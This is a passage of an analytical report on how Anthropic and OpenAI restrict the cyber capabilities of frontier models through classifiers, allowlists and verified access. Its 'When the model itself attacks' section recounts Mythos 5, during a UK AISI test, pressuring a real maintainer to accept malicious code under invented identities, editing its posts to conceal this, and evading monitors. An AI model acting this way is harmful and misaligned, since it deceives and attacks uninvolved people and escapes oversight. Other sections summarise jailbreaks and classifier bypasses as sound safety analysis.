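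The classifiers matter because the underlying model is very good at attacking software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for known flaws in Firefox. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest Claude model open to the public.

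### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic checks cyber requests in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numerical activity inside the model. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained on harmful cyber exchanges and simulated attacks. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

A user whose request is blocked usually still gets an answer, because Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. It does the same with suspected distillation attempts. It also diverts most requests about biology and chemistry, because it preferred an overly broad filter to delaying the release.

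The system card gives some idea of how well this works against users who don't try to hide what they're doing. In ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a component of the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The early steps of an attack presumably look like ordinary debugging, so the classifiers can't detect it until some of the work is done. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is almost exactly as useful for cyber tasks as Opus 4.8.

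CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that, in a test on open-source software, Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off can reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws when given a description of each. Its safeguards cut this to 1%. A request diverted to Opus 4.8 may therefore face a second denylist.

When the classifier flags a harmless request, diverting it does less harm than refusing it outright. A programmer whose question is diverted gets a somewhat worse answer and can carry on. A professional security tester benefits less from this, because Opus 4.8 may block the same work. Anthropic advises these testers to use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for vetted security professionals.

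### The four categories

After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should block. The account sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
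| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, testing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, investigating networks or people from open sources, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
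| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some things that defenders do. For instance, testers regularly try to evade antivirus software to find out whether it works. Anthropic prohibits help with this because it judges that attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

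The high-risk category covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report what they find. Anthropic's usage policy allows this work if the system's owner agrees, but Fable 5's classifiers block it even for a tester who has, for example, a signed contract from a hospital.

Some prohibited uses are hard to tell apart from permitted ones. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it is classed as benign. An analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch what it does is arguably doing both. Any written list has cases like this, and a classifier has to decide them in seconds, without confirmation from the analyst's employer.

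### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets the classifiers' boundary some way short of where it thinks danger begins, and calls the gap the "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block some requests that Anthropic believes are probably benign. Most of the low-risk category overlaps with this margin.

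A wider margin blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's, knowing this would annoy people, so that everyone could use the model's other abilities.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour may be a fairly harmless one that the classifiers were blocking only as a precaution. Anthropic worries more about narrow jailbreaks that unlock a dangerous behaviour, and most about "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a range of dangerous behaviours with a single technique.

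Fable 5 has an ordinary denylist for most subjects, but the margin reverses the default near cybersecurity, where ambiguous requests are refused unless they look safe. An intruder therefore has to do more than avoid a few forbidden topics. However, honest security workers also face this default all day because their work is in that area.

### What the 5% figure leaves out

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the average could still be below 5%, even though the model would be useless for security work.

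The figure also combines cybersecurity with biology, chemistry and distillation, and it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block. So it is not a false-positive rate, though a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it one. In that practitioner's own tests, legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more than 5% of the time. Common terms such as "CVE", the label for an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, were often enough to trigger them.

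Other practitioners had similar experiences in June. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that Fable 5 had diverted routine incident response, detection work and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

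These are anecdotes from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. But Anthropic's benign category includes both secure coding and incident response. If the reports are accurate, the classifiers were failing by Anthropic's own standard, and the dispute is partly about how well they apply that standard as well as where it should be.

On some benchmarks, the safeguards intervened much more often than Anthropic's average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The biology and chemistry classifiers probably caused most of that drop. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a combined rate of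 22.0%. Judging by these rates, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the share of sessions in Anthropic's figure.

### The bypass that Amazon found

Anthropic focused heavily on evasion before the launch. Its testing included a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts, which, according to SC Media, produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones on simpler tasks. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. In about two days, it had extended this to multi-step attacks, though it did not complete a long one. The institute cautioned against using those times to measure the strength of the safeguards.

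Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described such protections to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the capability remains in the model. Anthropic more or less agrees. It thinks nobody can make a model fully jailbreak-proof, and it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they do much damage.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report led to a US export order on 12 June, and Anthropic took the model offline until 1 July.

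Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

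That is persuasive about the flaws but less so about the demonstration. In the categories Anthropic published afterwards, finding a flaw that other models can find is low-risk, but writing an exploit is high-risk, with no exception for exploits that a weaker model could write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the finding simply as a jailbreak that got the model to write an exploit. Both descriptions seem fair to me, because the safeguards failed to block something on the list, but the failure gave an attacker very little.

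Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in some of the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so, like the trial of the updated DNA screening tools, it doesn't measure how well the defence would work against a method nobody has tried yet.

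Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Programmers around the world therefore faced more interruptions, even though they, or an attacker, could get the blocked help from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept this, since its model was offline at the time, but it's hard to see much security benefit.

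### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Software flaws have had a standard scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft defines five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

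Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

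They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if no quick repair is possible. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

The draft illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that a huge number of other programs use. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a high score for capability gain. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker could have used a free one.

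By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would presumably score at or near zero if Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in the report. A government official with such a score could have compared June's jailbreak with others before deciding what to do. But the official would also have had to trust whoever did the scoring, and in this case Anthropic, whose product was offline, tested the weaker models itself.

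I think the rule is right in principle, but it fits less well when the attackers are amateurs. The draft reserves its highest scores for capability gain for jailbreaks that help experts, but the attackers in the UK cybersecurity agency's November report exploited only familiar weaknesses. A jailbreak that let thousands of unskilled people attack old, unpatched systems could do a lot of damage without adding to what an expert can already do. The draft's other three scores would capture some of this, but only if assessors go on to them after giving a zero for capability gain.

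### Fewer blocks in later versions

Anthropic said at launch that it would reduce false positives, and it has reported large reductions since.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5 with the new classifier | 1 July | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
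| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Combined, the last two reductions would bring cyber blocks down to roughly a sixth of their earlier level. This is only a rough estimate, because the September figure describes some users' sessions, while the November one comes from early testing across three Anthropic products. Blocks on biology requests also fell, by 85% in September according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and by about another 40% in November.

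Some of the reduction came from shortening the list of blocked uses. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws, which Anthropic had already allowed with Opus 5, released between the two Fables. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 diverted cyber requests less often than Fable 5. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 5, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it, so its safeguards still triggered more easily.

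The rest presumably came from better classifiers. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's despite blocking far less (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If so, many of the earlier blocks added no protection.

Fable 5.1's launch figures show how false positives can lower a model's performance on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model and paddo found no cybersecurity among the tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap, but Anthropic attributed it to cyber safeguards that intervened during the test. Anthropic also described those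 safeguards as an earlier, less precise version, so customers may have lost less performance than the benchmark suggests.

A falling number of blocks can also mislead because some of the people who ran into the safeguards most often may have gone elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. When a security team leaves, its blocked requests disappear from the statistics, and the denylist looks more accurate than it is. Anthropic could address this by publishing a separate rate for security work, which would be more informative than an average across all users.

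### A boundary that depends on other companies' models

Most denylists cover something fixed, such as a microbe or a chip's speed, but part of Fable 5's list depends on what other models can do. Anthropic aims to block "high-uplift" flaw-finding, which it defines as work that other widely available models can't easily do. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests should therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, shrinking the list even if Fable hasn't changed.

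It is difficult to apply, though, because someone who asks Fable to check a file for flaws makes the same request whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Fable could find. The classifiers can also examine the answer, but they can't determine whether other models would have found the flaw. Someone has to test those models. Anthropic can do this for a single report, as it did for Amazon's, but hardly for every conversation. Opening source-code searches to everyone in Fable 5.1 also removed the need for this judgement in much ordinary work.

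Comparing a model with other companies' products can also understate how much its refusals protect people. GPT-5.5 may be able to find a flaw, but OpenAI can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. Open-weight models are a better comparison for a company deciding whether its own refusals still protect anyone, because attackers can use those models unobserved. Otherwise each company could cite the others' products as a reason to relax its restrictions, even if all of those products had safeguards.

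Anthropic uses more than the classifiers to catch new kinds of misuse. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that having Claude assess each conversation has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This can help Anthropic update the list and ban the users responsible, but the assessment happens after the model has answered.

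Better classifiers won't separate legitimate from malicious uses in the high-risk category, because a hired penetration tester and an attacker can send exactly the same request. Anthropic says it expects to block these uses until it can better limit access to "known good actors". Five months after the launch, Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic has turned to vetting users. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program, and by November organisations could apply through it for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

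## Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos 5, open to named organisations

Mythos 5 succeeded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and also kept from the public. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it only to organisations whose software many other people depend on, so that they could find and repair flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool.

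Anthropic restricted the model because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, according to its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic said it had still to develop those safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5, which gave the public a model of this class after a nine-week wait. Fable 5's classifiers still blocked the cyber abilities that Glasswing's partners were using.

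### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* web page names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. On 2 June, after working with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, few of which were in the first group.

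The main published criterion is how much damage an attack on the organisation's software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An organisation doesn't have to be large to qualify. A few volunteers who maintain a widely used encryption library might, while a big regional hospital probably wouldn't.

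Outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied the criterion. Anthropic did not explain how it makes these estimates, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that it did not identify the new partners or their countries. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not list those requirements in its June announcement. It may have a good reason to keep the names private, since thieves could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal. But without the names, a water company that Anthropic did not select can't compare itself with the new partners.

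Partners may use the model for defensive work. Anthropic's examples include scanning partners' own code, writing patches, checking software before release, detecting attacks, and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Another example is penetration testing, which Fable 5's classifiers block even for professionals. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for partners and other participants.

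### More than 10,000 flaws

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A gap that large is probably due in large part to the model, although the comparison was not controlled, since the Firefox versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

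Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been confirmed or fixed. It gave much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
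| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired it | 75 |

The model was right that a flaw existed in 90.6% of the checked cases, but right about its severity in only 62.4%. If the partners' total also relies on the model's severity ratings, and those ratings were about as accurate, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000 than 10,000. That would still be a large number for about 50 organisations in their first weeks.

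The lower rows matter more for security. Maintainers had repaired only one in seven of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for raw reports. Anthropic suspected that it had missed some unannounced repairs, and part of the delay is normal because the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers, who were already receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

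If Mythos Preview finds a flaw and nobody repairs it, the next capable model can find it too. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can repair their own code quickly. Companies using Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was open to the public. Those flaws were not necessarily serious, so the number isn't comparable with the 75 above. Still, it suggests that many defenders outside Glasswing could repair many flaws with a weaker model and enough staff.

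### The defenders left out

Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With about 200 organisations in the programme, the allowlist covered at most about one in a thousand of them. Tech Brew (2026) highlighted in April that CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, did not yet have the model.

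Many of those left out still benefit. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, including people in countries with no partner. But Mozilla's repairs don't protect a government's own tax system or the software that a small company wrote for itself. These organisations are also the least likely to have a skilled security team. Ranking organisations by how many people one attack could reach will nearly always put them last, even if together they serve as many people as a large partner.

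In August Anthropic announced several ways to reach more defenders. One was to build Mythos 5 into security companies' products. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. Claude Security also began scanning with Mythos 5, so any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could get the model's findings about its code. A person has to approve each patch.

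Both measures replace an allowlist of users with an allowlist of outputs, which lets Anthropic serve people it has not vetted individually. The protection is incomplete because an attacker could copy an open-source program into an account, scan it as if it were their own, and use the description of any unrepaired flaw. The attacker would still have to write the exploit with another tool.

Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source software. It gives out Claude credits, starting with a small number of large pilot grants to organisations that help maintainers repair flaws or automate the work. Credits can buy more scanning and more draft patches, but someone who knows the project still has to review them. Maintainers had said in the spring that they were short of time, so cash for their wages might have helped more. Anthropic donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

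Security professionals could also seek access through the Cyber Verification Program, which, unlike Glasswing, takes applications. Accepted teams face fewer blocks when they use Claude's Opus and Sonnet models for penetration testing, vulnerability research and similar work on systems they have permission to protect. In August Anthropic promised to extend the program to Mythos-class models, beginning with defensive work such as confirming reported vulnerabilities, and by November organisations could apply for that access.

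With this programme, Anthropic moves from naming who gets access towards setting criteria for it, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. It is less clear what a lone researcher should do, because Anthropic's August announcement mostly describes the members as organisations and teams, and many people who find flaws in their spare time belong to neither.

### The advantage to large companies

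Critics also see Glasswing as a private club for large companies. Tech Jacks Solutions asked who governs a coalition whose members compete with one another. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for instance, sell security products and could use Mythos Preview months before most of their smaller rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft used the model and also offered it to other participants through their cloud services. The August plan could increase the advantage, because defenders who can't get Mythos directly may have to buy it inside a partner's product.

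Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose repairs would protect the most people, and that it always meant to widen access. It gave the scanning tools it had developed with partners to outside security teams that asked for them and qualified. Security companies outside the programme can also register interest in building Mythos 5 into their products.

The reply is convincing about the first choice of partners. If only 50 organisations can have a dangerous tool, the makers of the main operating systems and browsers are an obvious place to start, and nearly all of them are large. The reply is less convincing about competition between security vendors, because a smaller company may lose customers while it waits for access. Anthropic could answer that complaint better if it published its requirements and a deadline for deciding on applications.

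### The outsiders who got in

The allowlist seems to have failed on its first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with information about how Anthropic had previously organised its systems, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later.

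Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The details about the group come from Bloomberg, but Anthropic's statement does not contradict them.

The intrusion did not require a mistake by any approved partner. However carefully Anthropic vets 50 companies, the people who build, test or host the model also need some access, and they are not on the public list. The intrusion also went unreported for two weeks. The people it let in had every reason to keep quiet, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder relied on complaints from users wrongly refused access to expose an allowlist's mistakes.

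David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. "The more they add to this elite group," he said, the likelier it was that the wrong person would get in. Some invented numbers show how quickly the risk could grow. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

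1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% for 50 organisations, and 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% for 200.

Expanding the programme to help small defenders therefore makes leaks more likely, unless the newcomers are more secure than the first partners or get a less powerful form of access. This is a good argument for the August products, which pass on the model's findings without letting customers prompt it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a Discord group could get it. That is possible, but Lindner offered no evidence.

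### When the model itself attacks

Vetting is meant to keep out dangerous users, but a model can also cause harm that its user did not ask for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that Anthropic trusts to test its models with the cyber classifiers off, gave Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The model attacked at least one party outside the simulation, though nobody had asked it to.

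UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

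In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, which later agents in the test found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

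AISI contributed to the problem by giving the agents internet access and not telling them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but the same thing happened in other runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

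AISI cautioned that the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Glasswing's members receive Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. Their setup may therefore be closer to AISI's than the public's is, although a member scanning its own code has less need to give the model open internet access.

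AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, went back to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that an agent relies on during long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer.

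After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample when it continued the task. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in three of 25 samples. An instruction in the user's original prompt might work better, but a bank that uses the model on its live systems would want a more reliable safeguard.

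The behaviour was not limited to models on an allowlist. Five of the other six models in this experiment, including the public Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, also often attacked after giving the right answer when asked. The sixth, Opus 5.5, made no attacks, possibly in part because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its conduct.

Relaxing safeguards for trusted users may therefore remove a protection that those users need. A classifier can block malicious code whether or not the user asked for it. AISI did not run the test with the classifiers on, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped this attack. An approved organisation that works without them still needs another way to control the model.

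Monitoring is one option, though it has to be quick. AISI's staff did not discover the attack until three days after the unsanctioned actions began, when general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can also miss an attack if that reasoning has led the model to treat its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded this about one of its own monitors after its earlier incidents.

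AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach. A Glasswing partner could likewise limit Mythos 5's connections to the partner's own code and test systems. That would be a second allowlist, covering the systems the model may connect to. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement whether its security requirements include one.

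## Verified access to OpenAI's security and life-science models

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself, and an organisation it overlooked had no way to apply. People and organisations can apply to OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI checks applicants against criteria, and in principle anyone who passes gets models that refuse less security work. But OpenAI has kept some discretion at every level, and it uses more discretion for its strongest models.

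### Why OpenAI checks the person

The programme began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or planning an attack. Knowing who is asking gives OpenAI some information that the request lacks. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions on such requests had caused trouble for people acting in good faith. It also expected many other companies to release capable models soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

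In the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, while a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to grant access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

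Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced cyber capabilities "should reach defenders broadly", with more access for those who had earned more trust. Of the 17 participants it named, seven were banks, and five were among the 11 launch partners Anthropic had announced nine days earlier. At this stage, OpenAI's criteria had produced a list much like Anthropic's, though large companies may have been quicker to sign up and more willing to be named. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, and the first recipients included smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

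### The move to Daybreak

OpenAI released a limited preview of another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. On 10 August, it reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from several companies' leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The two tiers relaxed different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the system that screens cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that OpenAI had first released to a small group at the US government's request. Sol itself could still refuse requests. Red gave users a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks, such as developing exploits.

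OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI expected the limits to prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might stop tasks unrelated to security.

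On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model would go first to a small number of approved customers. An organisation now needed separate approval for this model as well as approval for Daybreak Red.

### What each tier checks and unlocks

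By late November 2026, OpenAI had the following levels. Governments use a separate application.

| Level | What OpenAI checks | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An ordinary account | Secure coding, code review and patching | Most exploit writing and simulated attacks |
| Blue, for individuals | Age, government ID, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Advanced attack techniques, and relaxed safeguards on the newest models |
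| Blue, for organisations | The business, its security work and its suitability | The same, for staff whom an administrator selects | The same |
| Red, for organisations only | Separate eligibility and central control of staff logins | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | Unauthorised testing, and services to outside customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, approval for this model and a verified security setup | GPT-6 Cyber | The same as Red |

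A hardware security key is a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy, so a thief who has only the password can't use the account. This solves the simplest version of the stolen-account problem in the invented example that opens this report. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires a list of the network addresses from which an organisation may send API requests. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding app, have to turn it on before a request. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, since approved engineers keep the ordinary safeguards when doing ordinary work.

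OpenAI measures each tier's effect by how often a model completes a request instead of refusing it. The figures below for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the August announcement and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Type of request | Standard | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw | 5% | 90% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% |
| Advanced techniques, such as combining exploits or bypassing logins | 1.5% | 2.0% |

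Blue access therefore makes a large difference to a defender checking whether an attacker could use a flaw they have found, but almost none to advanced attack work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had annoyed researchers. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. These cookies can give access to accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. A professional tester may need this program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but the model would probably also help a thief whom OpenAI had approved by mistake.

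Relaxed safeguards are harder to get on the newest models. OpenAI reports that Blue raised Astra's completion rate for demonstration exploits from 2.4% to 92%. But Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval, so most of them can't benefit. The later GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for every user who wants fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to bring the relaxed version of Astra to Blue.

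In August OpenAI described both tiers, Blue and Red, as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as an exception. A skilled freelancer who proves their identity, buys the security key and describes their work honestly therefore still has no way to apply for the tools that a bank's testers use.

### What approved users agree to

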